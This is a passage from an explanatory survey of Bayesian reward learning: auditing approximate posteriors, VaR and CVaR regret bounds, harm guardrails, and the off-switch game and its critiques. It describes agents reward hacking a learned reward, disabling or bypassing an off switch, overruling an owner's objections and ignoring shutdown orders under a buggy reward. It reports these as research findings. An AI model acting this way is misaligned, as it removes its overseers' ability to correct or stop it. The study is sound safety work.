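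new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability)

The gain K is large in directions that are both uncertain and relevant to the answer. The filter needs only the latest answer, whereas the competing methods retrained on all previous answers. A run of the filter took 12 minutes on average across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each. The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network, took 355 minutes, and MCMC on the last layer took 780 minutes.

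PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers as well as or better than the four alternatives. On the single task where Zhou and Biyik measured calibration, it had the lowest calibration error, meaning its predicted probabilities were closest to how often those answers occurred. Both results concern predicted answers, though, and two quite different rewards can predict the same answers. Choosing questions carefully did not help PreferenceEKF significantly more than asking random ones, although it did help three of the other methods.

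Most of the answers in these experiments were synthetic, and none of the methods predicted answers from a crowd of real people well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the annotators, which a single bell curve cannot represent. They also leave open whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

### Several people, several computers

A posterior over groups of people can represent such disagreement, but takes more computation. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* alternates between two updates. It first assigns each demonstration to an existing group, or to a new one, with a probability that depends on the group's size and on how well its reward explains the demonstration. It then proposes new reward weights for each group, plans again with those weights, and accepts or rejects them,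 as PolicyWalk does.

The problem was small, with 100 squares and 20 demonstrations of 20 steps from two kinds of expert. The run that separated the two kinds perfectly took 500 rounds and 134 seconds. Dividing a 100-round run among eight processors made it 4.8 times as fast, but the grouping score fell from 0.80 to 0.14, not far above chance.

This happened because of how the software merged the processors' results after each round. It treated two groups as the same only if their weights agreed to within one millionth, but each processor had adjusted its copy slightly, so one group turned into several. The error in the reward weights hardly changed, so a test of the weights alone would have missed the problem. Updating the weights on one central processor should prevent it, though none of the experiments tested this.

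### What to demand of an approximate posterior

An auditor who receives a posterior from one of these methods has to establish that the algorithm computed it properly before asking whether its assumptions about people are sound. A coverage test is a natural first check. The supplier draws many rewards from the prior, simulates people who have those rewards, runs the algorithm on their behaviour and counts how often its 90% intervals contain the true reward. In 100 independent trials, a properly calibrated method's intervals will usually contain it between 84 and 96 times. That many trials would be enough to detect coverage as low as AVRIL's 52%, but not to reliably detect coverage of 85%.

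The intervals should be for quantities that affect decisions, such as the number of minutes a close pass is worth. The supplier should also report how wide the intervals are compared with the prior's, since the prior passes a coverage test without using any data. Repeating the test with simulated people who break the assumptions, for instance with a β of 0.1 when the algorithm assumes 0.5, shows how quickly coverage deteriorates. The same tests work for a belief head, a part of a network trained to output the distribution directly.

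Coverage is an average, so it can hide errors that cancel out. Comparing the fast method with a slow, exact one on a reduced version of the task can reveal them. Bajgar and colleagues argue that this is one of the main uses of ValueWalk, which can also show the shape of the true posterior before anyone assumes a bell curve. For the delivery robot, the reduced task might be a few streets instead of the whole town. The comparison should include the tails if anyone plans to calculate loss bounds from the posterior. The comparison cannot detect a wrong human model, because both methods use the same one. In the roadworks example, an exact sampler would also assign a 99.1% probability to w being 20.

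The auditor should also see how the result changes with the settings, including the random seed, β, the prior and any weight such as λ. Zhou and Biyik report that PreferenceEKF is sensitive to all three of its noise settings, and that poor choices make it learn too much or too little from each answer. But a result can be stable across settings and still be wrong if the algorithm has not run for long enough. When the Gibbs sampler ran for 300 rounds instead of 500, it wrongly found three groups instead of two at each of three values of the setting that controls how readily it opens new groups.

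## Bounding the loss from being wrong about the reward

Computing a policy's regret under every reward in the posterior gives a probability distribution over losses. A bound summarises that distribution in one number, and the choice of summary can change which action ranks best.

### Two criteria that disagree

Suppose the delivery robot must use the posterior from its owner's single walk to choose between an 8-minute route with one close pass and a 20-minute route with none.

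| w | Posterior | Score, quick route | Score, slow route | Regret, quick route | Regret, slow route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | −9 | −20 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.345 | −13 | −20 | 0 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.554 | −28 | −20 | 8 | 0 |

The expected regret is 0.101 × 11 + 0.345 × 7 = 3.53 for the slow route and 0.554 × 8 = 4.43 for the quick route. A robot that minimises expected regret therefore takes the slow route.

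A more cautious operator might look at value at risk (VaR), a loss that the policy exceeds only with a small stated probability:

VaR at level α = the smallest x for which P(regret ≤ x) ≥ α

The slow route loses at most 7 with probability 0.899, which is less than 0.95, so its 95% VaR is 11. The quick route's 95% VaR is 8, so a robot that minimises it takes the quick route.

An auditor can see from the table why the two criteria disagree. The slow route is less likely to be the wrong choice, but it loses more when it is wrong: 11 points if the owner hardly minds close passes. The cautious robot is therefore the one that passes close to a pedestrian. Its caution protects the owner from a mistake about the owner's reward, and the pedestrian affects the calculation only through w. At 85%, however, the slow route's VaR is 7 and it is again the better choice, so a contract that limits VaR has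 to state the level.

VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond it. Suppose the designers had included a fourth candidate, w = 500, with a posterior probability of 2%. The quick route would lose 488 points under it, but its 95% VaR would still be 8. Its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, would be (0.02 × 488 + 0.03 × 8) / 0.05 = 200. With only the original three candidates, CVaR equals VaR at this level for each route (11 and 8).

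### From samples to a confidence bound

Realistic posteriors come as samples instead of a three-row table. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first practical procedure for turning such samples into a bound:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, find the best policy and compute how much value the tested policy loses against it.
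3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at position k, a little beyond position αN.

The extra distance allows for the luck of the draw. For 95% confidence,

k = αN + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, k is 961 instead of 950. About 101 of the delivery robot's 1,000 samples would have w = 1, so the 961st loss for the slow route would be 11.

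The two probabilities in the result are easy to confuse. The level α describes uncertainty about the reward, while the 95% confidence covers only the error from finite sampling. The formula also assumes independent samples, so an MCMC sampler has to produce N effective samples.

Brown and Niekum tested the procedure on 200 random grids of 81 squares, scaling each list of reward weights so that its absolute values added up to 1. The 95% VaR bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. It averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older type of bound, based only on how fast averages converge as data accumulate, was 142.59 after one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

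They also compared it with a worst-case bound that uses no probabilities over rewards. This bound compares the average feature totals of the demonstrator and the tested policy, and assumes the reward puts all its weight on the feature whose totals differ most. In a driving simulator, they gave both methods one demonstration of a car that changed lanes at random but avoided collisions, and asked them to rank three policies.

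| Policy | Average collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95% VaR bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case method ranked the safe driver last because the driver's preference for one lane differed more from the demonstration than the other drivers' collisions did. The posterior inferred from the demonstrator's choices gave collisions more weight than lanes.

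### Bounds for Atari policies

Bounding a policy's regret from above requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward, which is too slow for Atari. In their 2020 work on Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues therefore bounded the policy's total reward from below. They played the policy to measure its average totals for the 64 learned features, multiplied these by every sampled weight vector, and reported the 5th percentile of the results.

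This lower bound showed that the do-nothing policy in Beam Rider was a poor choice, even though it had the highest average predicted score. The policy's bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best of the partly trained players. The policy was exploiting a flaw in the learned reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

In Breakout, the bound was less helpful at first.

| Policy | Real score | Average and lower bound, 12 ranked demonstrations | Average and lower bound, 2 more added |
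|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest partly trained player | 1.9 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Best partly trained player | 41.2 | 13.9 and 6.2 | 26.3 and 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 and −370.2 | 606.8 and 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 and 1.0 | −5.0 and −13.5 |

With the original demonstrations, the best policy looked by far the riskiest, and never releasing the ball looked safer than playing badly. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the posterior left open the possibility that hitting the upper bricks was undesirable. Adding one recording of each suspicious policy, ranked correctly against the others, fixed both errors. The low bound correctly reflected missing evidence, but not whether the policy was good or bad.

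The bounds also correctly ranked four human recordings of Beam Rider, including one by a player who moved and fired but deliberately avoided hitting enemies. They are useful only for such comparisons. Because the method fixes the length of the weight vector, a bound of 31.5 is not measured in game points, so an operator could not write it into a contract.

### Deciding when the robot has seen enough

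A robot can also use a bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024), the robot stops once the 95% VaR of its regret falls below a user-chosen threshold. The paper also replaces the approximate formula for k with an exact one, which matters when samples are few. With 50 samples, for example, the approximate formula gives the largest loss as a bound with 95% confidence, but the true confidence is 92%.

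Dividing the regret by the value that a random policy would lose makes thresholds meaningful across tasks. A threshold of 0.3 then allows at most 30% of a random policy's loss. This removes the dependence on arbitrary reward units but hides the size of the stakes. A robot that picks at random between two routes is right half the time, so always taking the wrong route gives a normalized regret of 200%, whether that route loses 8 points or 11. When the units already mean something, as minutes do, the raw regret is more informative.

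In two simulated tasks with a finite number of states, the robot almost always stopped at the right time. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a robot that held some back to test itself. For the same thresholds, the older type of bound would have required 65,000 to 3.7 million demonstrations, depending on the threshold and the version. Checking after every demonstration does not in itself undermine the guarantee, because a correct posterior probability of 95% is still 95% whenever the robot stops.

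Eleven people then taught the robot themselves. It stopped after seeing actions in 22% of the states in a grid task and 25% in a driving task, while the two comparison methods needed 45% to 69%. Participants rated its policies slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate simulation, mistaken demonstrations made the robot stop too early more often, but the rate stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were wrong.

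The robot can also choose what to ask. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) computes the VaR of the regret for each starting state and has the robot ask for help where it is highest. In a grid with few informative states, choosing questions at random took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this rule to bring the worst loss close to zero. A robot learning where to put a vase on a crowded table used the same rule, and the 95% VaR gave an accurate upper limit on its placement error. When Trinh and colleagues added such questions to their stopping rule, they saved another 13% of the states.

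A costly mistake may come several steps after the starting state, so the riskiest starting state is not always the best place to request a demonstration. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the individual decisions that could be mistaken. They want a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning its regret stays below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. If no single decision loses more than (1 − γ)ε, the discounted losses add up to at most ε. Their method labels each decision as correct, wrong by less than this amount, or wrong by more, and requests the demonstration that should reveal the most about these labels.

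They proved the first bound on the number of demonstrations for an expert who makes mistakes. If S is the number of states, A the number of actions and h the initial uncertainty about the labels, the expected number of single-state demonstrations is at most

4h A²(A − 1)³ S / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

The theorem guarantees that the process ends, but the number it gives is far too large to plan with. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion. In experiments on grids of 100 squares, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached this standard within 50 demonstrations. On a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, querying the states with the highest VaR worked about as well. The proof assumes that β is known.

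### Planning with the bound

All of these methods calculate the risk of a policy that the robot has already chosen. Finding the policy with the lowest VaR is much harder, and no efficient general method is known. CVaR is easier to optimise because it is a convex function, which means that a search cannot get stuck at a merely local best. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use this to choose the policy that maximises

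λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of performance)

At λ = 1 the robot optimises only for the average, and at λ = 0 only for the worst cases. With a set of sampled rewards, the problem becomes a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation. A laptop solved it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

The best policy may be randomised. In the delivery example, suppose performance is the negative of regret and the operator cares about the worst 5%. The robot does best by taking the quick route with probability 11/19, or 58%. It then loses an average of 4.63 points per trip if w is 1 or 20, and less if w is 5. Its 95% CVaR is therefore 4.63, well below the 8 or 11 it would have if it always took the same route. This mixture is the programme's solution unless λ is above 0.92. On any one trip, however, the owner can still lose 8 or 11 points.

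Brown and colleagues found similar hedging in a simulated factory with uncertain repair costs. The policy with the best average performance never replaced a part, while the most cautious one sometimes replaced parts in middle-aged machines and always did in the oldest. In a second example, an agent had seen a demonstrator avoid red squares but did not know how bad they were. When it aimed for a high total reward in the worst cases, it took a shortcut through one red square, because the longer path over white squares might be costly too. It avoided red entirely when its cautious objective was instead to do well compared with the demonstrator. An auditor therefore needs to know λ, the tail fraction and how the agent measures performance.

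*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the approach to continuous tasks in which the agent does not know how its actions affect the world. According to the original work, the method does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty that the posterior contains. The method can also fail to help if an approximate posterior misrepresents the extremes, as happened with the cautious policies computed with QVIRL.

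### Bounding the probability of harm

A VaR bound averages over rewards, so a 95% bound can fail every time for an owner whose true weight lies in the remaining 5%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a bound that holds whichever candidate is true. Its candidates are complete theories of how the data arise, and it bounds the probability of a specified harm instead of regret. A guardrail would reject any action whose bound is too high.

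They illustrate the idea with a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the members' predictions were averaged, the others could outvote that member. Taking the highest predicted probability of harm can never understate the danger, but it could let one absurd theory block every action. Their guardrail therefore takes the highest prediction among theories that are still plausible.

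It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share s of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose that

s < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the plausible set at every time step, and the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability predicted by any theory in the set. This holds even if the agent's actions change what data it sees. The proof uses the fact that the posterior probability of the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior.

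For the delivery robot, harm means a loss to the owner of more than 10 points. The slow route causes harm only if w = 1, and the quick route never does. Each weight had a prior of one third, so a 95% guarantee requires s below 0.017. All three weights then stay in the set, and the guardrail rejects the slow route, although its average probability of harm is only 10%. With s = 0.2, w = 1 drops out and the slow route looks harmless, but the guarantee falls to 40%. With a million equally likely candidates, a 95% guarantee would require s below 5 in 100 million, and almost any candidate could block an action.

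Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

They tested the guardrails on a simulated ten-lever machine that exploded if a reward was too high. With a small s, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, and with s close to 1 the machine often exploded. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior prevented all explosions when the permitted risk per action was low, and intermediate values of s performed about as well. At a permitted risk of 10% per action, even a guardrail given the true theory failed often. Over 25 actions, a 10% risk each time gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion, so an operator needs a limit on risk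 for the whole task.

The work leaves several problems open, including how to compute such posteriors, how to limit excessive caution, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate. Recording harm is also a problem because, as long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theory that harm occurred from the theory that someone recorded harm. Yet an agent trying only to avoid the record would behave very differently.

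### Later work on Bayesian guardrails

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system built around a Bayesian predictor that has no goals of its own. The predictor averages the probability of harm over all plausible explanations. This avoids relying on a single explanation, but loses the protection that the most pessimistic plausible member provides in the committee example.

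Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether training could accidentally produce a predictor that hides danger. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C limits how much training can increase that fraction. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and the case for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Both are plausibility arguments, and the work does not measure R or C for a real system.

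The theorem also defines danger by the exact posterior's predictions rather than by actual outcomes. Bengio and colleagues state that the theorem leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. A complete guarantee would need both the 2026 bound, which connects a trained network to the posterior, and the 2024 bounds, which connect the posterior to the truth.

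Incoherence is one sign of a poor approximation. The probability of an event should equal the average of its probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by how likely each explanation is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models meet this condition without special training, and notes that earlier work found them violating simpler rules of probability.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) analyses a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. Over time, the agent's average loss per step compared with the best mentor shrinks to zero. The analysis also guarantees that the agent's own planning will not cause any given event with a simple description before a mentor has caused it. The agent relies on an idealised prior, and finding a version that a computer could run remains future work.

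### When an assumption fails

Every bound computed from a posterior depends on the posterior's assumptions, but bounds can fail in different ways. For example, if the sampler misses w = 1, the slow route's 95% VaR drops from 11 to 7, below the quick route's 8, and the cautious robot changes its choice. More samples or an exact comparison can reveal this sampling error.

A wrong human model is harder to detect. After the ten days of unnoticed roadworks, the slow route would have a 95% VaR of zero, although it would actually lose 11 points. The 2024 theorem shows how badly the assumptions had failed. If the true theory had been among the candidates, the chance of its probability falling to 4 in 100 million would have been at most about one in eight million. But the true theory was "w = 1 and the road is closed", which the robot had never considered.

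Brown and Niekum found a less extreme version in their grids. When the simulated demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time, an assumed β between 1 and 10 gave reliable bounds. With β = 50, the bounds were tighter but often understated the true loss, which shows that a tighter bound can result from overconfidence.

The effect of the prior is easier to check, because an auditor can replace the prior and recalculate. Raising the prior probability of w = 1 from 33% to 48%, and lowering the other two probabilities equally, would make the two routes equally good on average. A council that thinks 48% is too high can accept the robot's choice of the route that is better on average without agreeing on an exact prior.

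Some conclusions hold even if both the prior and β are wrong. If w lies anywhere between 1 and 20, the quick route loses at most 8 points and the slow route at most 11. These maximum losses equal the 95% VaR figures here because each extreme candidate had more than a 5% probability. But they depend on the assumed range. If w were 40, the quick route would lose 28 points, and if the owner cared about something the features leave out, such as noise at night, no limit on w would bound the loss. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about predictive models in robots. Calibrated probabilities cannot make up for a missing variable, so a system should state the limits of its model and monitor whether critical assumptions still hold.

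### Bounds without a posterior

A tester can also bound the behaviour of an agent without a posterior. If the agent completes 59 randomly chosen trips without hitting anyone, the tester can be 95% confident that it hits someone on fewer than 5% of such trips. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trips without an accident. The tester needs no human model, no prior over rewards and no access to the network to calculate these bounds.

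They need a definition of harm and test trips that resemble real use, and they need many trips when harms are rare. *agent-risk* (2026) gives a lower limit on the number of episodes needed to certify an agent from samples. Suppose the permitted harm rate is 1%, the agent's true rate is 0.5%, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. The lower limit is then about 1,700 episodes on average.

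Guardrails can have statistical guarantees too. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies conformal calibration, a method for agents that use software tools. In a simple version, a tester scores 99 known harmful actions by how dangerous they look, then blocks any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of those scores. A new harmful action from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of going unblocked. Meeting this guarantee may require blocking every action, and the guarantee may not hold once blocking changes what the agent tries next.

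To turn test counts into a loss, an operator still needs a weight for each close pass, which a posterior over w can supply. The posterior cannot show how often the robot's camera misses a pedestrian, so limiting the total loss requires both the test counts and the posterior.

Brown and Niekum's procedure works for any policy, including one that a developer trained end to end, so the robot does not have to hold this posterior itself. An auditor could collect the owner's walks, compute a posterior over w, and use it to bound the regret of a network that does not store a posterior. An agent that holds an explicit posterior can also calculate the bound before it acts, and can ask its owner or refuse the trip if the possible loss is too large.

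## Acting on the posterior: asking, deferring and accepting correction

An agent that is unsure of the reward can take the action with the highest expected reward, but it can also ask the person, wait for more evidence, or defer, meaning that it proposes an action and lets the person decide whether it goes ahead. The posterior determines how much the agent values each of these options, so an auditor can often work out in advance which one it will choose.

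### What an answer is worth

In the delivery robot's choice between the 8-minute route with a close pass and the 20-minute route without one, the slow route had the lower expected regret, 3.53 minutes. If the robot knew w exactly, it would always choose correctly and have no regret. Learning w is therefore worth 3.53 minutes, and the robot should ask its owner if asking takes less time than that.

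The robot doesn't need the exact value of w, because the slow route is better whenever w is above 12. Asking the owner which route to take is therefore worth the full 3.53 minutes. Asking whether w is 1 is worth only 1.11 minutes, because a "yes" would save 11 minutes but has probability 0.101, and after a "no" the robot would still take the slow route. Unreliable answers are worth less. If the owner names the wrong route one time in ten, the robot's expected regret after asking is 0.80 minutes, so the question is worth 2.73 minutes. An answer can also help on later trips. If the robot faces this choice every day, even a question that takes 10 minutes is expected to save more time than it takes by the third trip.

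I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, stresses that this holds only if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent cannot be certain of it. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. Planners that optimise CVaR could do the same, so an auditor should test whether they ask questions instead of assuming that they do.

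When nobody is available to answer, uncertainty gives an agent a reason to keep its options open. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an agent that will learn the true reward later but can find out nothing before then. If it has a fixed chance p of learning the reward at each step, its best policy in the meantime maximises

R′(s) = (1 − p) × average of R(s) + p × average of V*(s; R)

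with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages run over the possible rewards, and V*(s; R) is the most the agent could collect from state s once it knew that the reward was R. A high p makes the agent prefer states from which it could do well under many different rewards. A delivery robot waiting for an address would stay near a junction and keep out of dead ends.

### The off-switch game

People can also correct an agent by switching it off. An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

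In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a distribution over it. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer to the human, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot defers, a fully informed human who makes no mistakes allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. For any distribution over the action's value U, deferring to such a human is worth the average of max(U, 0), which can't be lower than the average of U, the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of not acting. If the robot thinks the action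 could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than both.

The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If the off switch were triggered at random, with the same probability for good and bad actions, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. Human mistakes also reduce the value of waiting, but not as much.

| Probability that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
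|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.80 | 5% | 4.00 | 7.40 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.70 | 9.90 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.70 | 9.40 |

In the last row, the robot stops deferring. With probability p that the action is good and an error rate e, deferring is better than acting only if

20 × (1 − p) × (1 − e) > 10 × p × e

The left side is the average harm the human prevents, and the right side is the average benefit the human blocks by mistake. With an error rate of 5%, the robot stops deferring once p exceeds 0.974. Even with a perfect human, the advantage at p = 0.99 is only 0.20, so the robot would not defer if waiting reduced the expected payoff by more than that.

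Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar condition for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the probability that the human allows the action rises with the action's value. A correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot therefore defers more when it is more uncertain and when the human's choices follow U more closely. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not defer, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason.

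Designers could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Listening without obeying

Neth uses an example from Russell to show that even a small chance of human error can make deferring worse than acting. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes that the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If the chance that her answer does not reflect what she wants is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking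 without asking.

Good's theorem still applies to Rob, because deferring is different from learning. A robot that defers has to do what the person says, while one that only learns from the answer can still decide for itself. Suppose Alice says no to the hotel, and her answers are wrong 2% of the time. The probability that she doesn't want it is then 84%. If she doesn't want it, booking loses her 5 on average, and if she does, it gains her 45. The expected value of booking is still +2.8, so if Rob were free to decide, he would take her refusal into account and book anyway.

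This is rational given Rob's beliefs, and if those beliefs are reasonable, it may even be what Alice would want. Neth objects that the off-switch result was supposed to protect people from a badly specified objective, but once answers can mislead the agent, whether it lets itself be switched off depends on its prior. A good prior may be as hard to specify as a good reward.

### A sign error that the posterior does not show

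The off-switch result also requires the robot's reward formula to be correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined what happens when the formula contains a bug. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

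Both of these are more than 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human tells it, even if the human orders a shutdown. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the average outcome by 2.5, and since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative.

An auditor who read only the robot's distribution over θ would miss this error, because the distribution could correctly give θ = 1 a probability of 99% while the code that turns θ into a score has the wrong sign. The delivery robot would have the same fault if its program added w for each close pass instead of subtracting it. The auditor therefore has to check the formula as well as the probabilities. Carey expects similar failures from wrong priors and wrong discount factors.

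### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a more general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain agent defers because the human has information it lacks, so once it has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has a reason to defer. An agent that foresees this may resist being switched off from the start, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

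The numbers from the off-switch game show how this could happen. When the action is good with probability 0.8 and the human errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth 7.40. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, find out for certain by other means whether the action is good, and act only if it is. That would be worth 8.00, so the robot would choose it over deferring if disabling the switch and investigating reduced the payoff by less than 0.60. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps its options open may prevent people from correcting it.

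In an exchange with Yudkowsky published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell replied that the objection assumes an agent that is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a prior probability of zero. He argued that an agent with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. People might object even to continued observation, so the agent should propose it first unless it is sure that observing is harmless. Russell added that if an agent gave people 99.9% of the value that one with the correct reward would have given them, they would probably still be far better off than without its help.

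Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the agent's average reward far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce an agent that does what people want, but even that agent would not let them switch it off or edit the rule. Russell drew a comparison with square roots, where writing down a correct algorithm is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that learning preferences is progress towards an agent that needs no correction, but denied that it helps people correct an agent that has learned the wrong thing.

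According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that people cannot correct. The delivery robot shows how much this depends on the candidates it considers. After the ten days of unnoticed roadworks, it gives w = 20 a probability of 99.1%, although the true value is 1. It proposes the 20-minute route, and the owner says no. If the robot assumes that owners answer wrongly 5% of the time, the probability of w = 20 falls only to 86%. The 20-minute route still looks 5.9 points better, so the robot would overrule the owner. If the owner objects again and the robot treats this as independent evidence, the probability falls to 24% and the robot gives way.

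If the designers had listed only 20, 30 and 40 as possible weights, the slow route would be better under all of them, and no number of objections would change the robot's choice. Russell is right that this would be a badly chosen prior, but an off switch is meant for cases in which the designers have made a mistake without noticing. A robot with a wrong model may refuse to stop just when the owner needs it to, even though refusing would do the owner no harm on average if the model were right.

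### When the robot knows something the human does not

So far the human has known everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has private information. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. The four combinations of computer and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

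| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and defers only when the code is modern. An assistant with exactly the same payoffs as the human, working with a perfectly rational human, therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch.

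Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if it has no relevant information that the human lacks, and that it never needs to defer if the human has none that the assistant lacks. Between these extremes, giving the human more information does not always make the assistant defer more. In one example with software versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always defers if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the full number, the assistant defers for only one of the two types of code, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33.

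This happens because deferring can itself give the human information. A human who knows that the assistant defers only for modern code learns from each request that the code is modern. Better information on either side can change which signal is most useful. If the assistant could tell the human everything it has seen, it could safely leave every decision to the human, but being able to share only part of it can make the assistant defer less. The analysis covers a single decision by a rational human and assumes that requests place no burden on the human's attention.

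An agent's requests are useful only if people understand what the requests mean. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot has detected a broken bracket that the supervisor cannot see. A retrieval is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, which gives the retrieval an expected value of +49, so she would approve it.

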